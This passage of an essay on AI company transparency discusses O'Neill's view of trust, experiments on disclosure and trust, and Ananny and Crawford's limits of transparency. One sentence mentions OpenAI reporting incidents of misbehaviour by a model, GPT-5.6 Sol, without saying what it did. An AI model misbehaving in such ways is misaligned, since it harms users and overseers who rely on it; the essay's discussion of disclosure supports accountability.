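The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that increasing trust is the wrong aim, so by her standard disclosure would not succeed merely by making people trust AI companies more. In her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, she said that people need to place trust well, which means trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. Someone is trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. People may trust a company that lacks these qualities, as they would a successful fraudster, or distrust one that has them.

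O'Neill doubted that openness alone would build trust. People may write blander reports if they know the reports will be published, and too much information can make it harder for readers to judge what is true. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did. By her argument, a rule against false or misleading statements, such as the one Anthropic proposed in 2025, matters more than a rule requiring longer system cards.

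Her distinction also changes how to interpret an opinion poll. Suppose two companies each publish a safety report, one describing careful work and the other careless work, and public trust in both rises by ten points. Publication has failed, because readers can't tell the companies apart. It would have succeeded if trust had risen for the careful company and fallen for the careless one, even if average trust had stayed the same.

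AI companies can easily damage their reputations by being candid. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour reassured METR, but a newspaper reader who sees only the list of incidents may reasonably conclude that OpenAI's models are worse than those of a competitor that reports none.

Experiments on transparency and trust offer only indirect evidence. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course where students marked each other's essays and software adjusted the marks. Some saw only their final grade, others also got an explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw the original marks and the calculation as well. Students whose grade was lower than they had expected trusted the process less, but the explanation restored their trust. Also showing them the marks and the calculation reduced it again. The amount of information made little difference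 to trust among students who got about the grade they expected.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI in their work, such as a teacher who marks with its help. Participants trusted them less than they trusted people who said nothing, although trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. This may encourage a company to reveal a problem that journalists are likely to discover, but it gives little reason to reveal one that would otherwise stay hidden.

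Neither study tested the reports that developers publish about their own models. Kizilcec's students had a personal stake in a single grade, while the reader of a system card must judge a company's conduct from hundreds of pages. A more direct experiment would give people reports from companies that experts had already rated on their safety work, and test whether readers had more trust in the companies the experts had rated higher.

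### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), a paper on demands that organisations reveal how their algorithms work, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people often treat seeing inside a system as if it were the same as being able to govern it. Of the ten limits of transparency they listed, the most important here is that disclosure can be separate from power. If nobody can punish or correct an organisation, revealing its faults may only make the public cynical.

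They also pointed out that an organisation can hide something important by publishing a great deal around it, and that a person can look at a system's code or data without understanding how it behaves. Systems also change, so what someone learned last month may be out of date. All three problems arise in frontier AI, where system cards are very long, even developers can't fully explain their models' behaviour, and updates are frequent.

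Without arguing for secrecy, Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the whole arrangement of staff, institutions, rules and machines around an algorithm, and ask who in it can be held accountable for harm. For an AI company, this means asking who can stop a release and what happens to that person if they ignore a warning, neither of which can be learned from the model's weights.

Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this in the 2024 edition of the transparency index. They agree that without public pressure or determined government scrutiny, organisations often carry on as before, and that companies can use transparency for show. They reply that disclosure helps when independent auditors, outside experts and the people affected can make use of it. The 2025 edition is somewhat closer to Ananny and Crawford's position because it adds indicators on who reviews a model before release,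 whether employees who report problems are protected, and what the company has promised governments.

The face-recognition audits support both sides of this argument. IBM and Microsoft improved their systems without a regulator ordering them to, so publicity had some effect by itself. But the fault was easy to measure, embarrassing and fairly cheap to fix. Stopping a profitable release is far more expensive, and a company that has published an alarming test result may still go ahead if the only penalty is brief criticism. Still, nobody could have held the three companies to account for the disparities before Buolamwini and Gebru measured them, which is a good reason to want disclosure even where it isn't enough to change what companies do.
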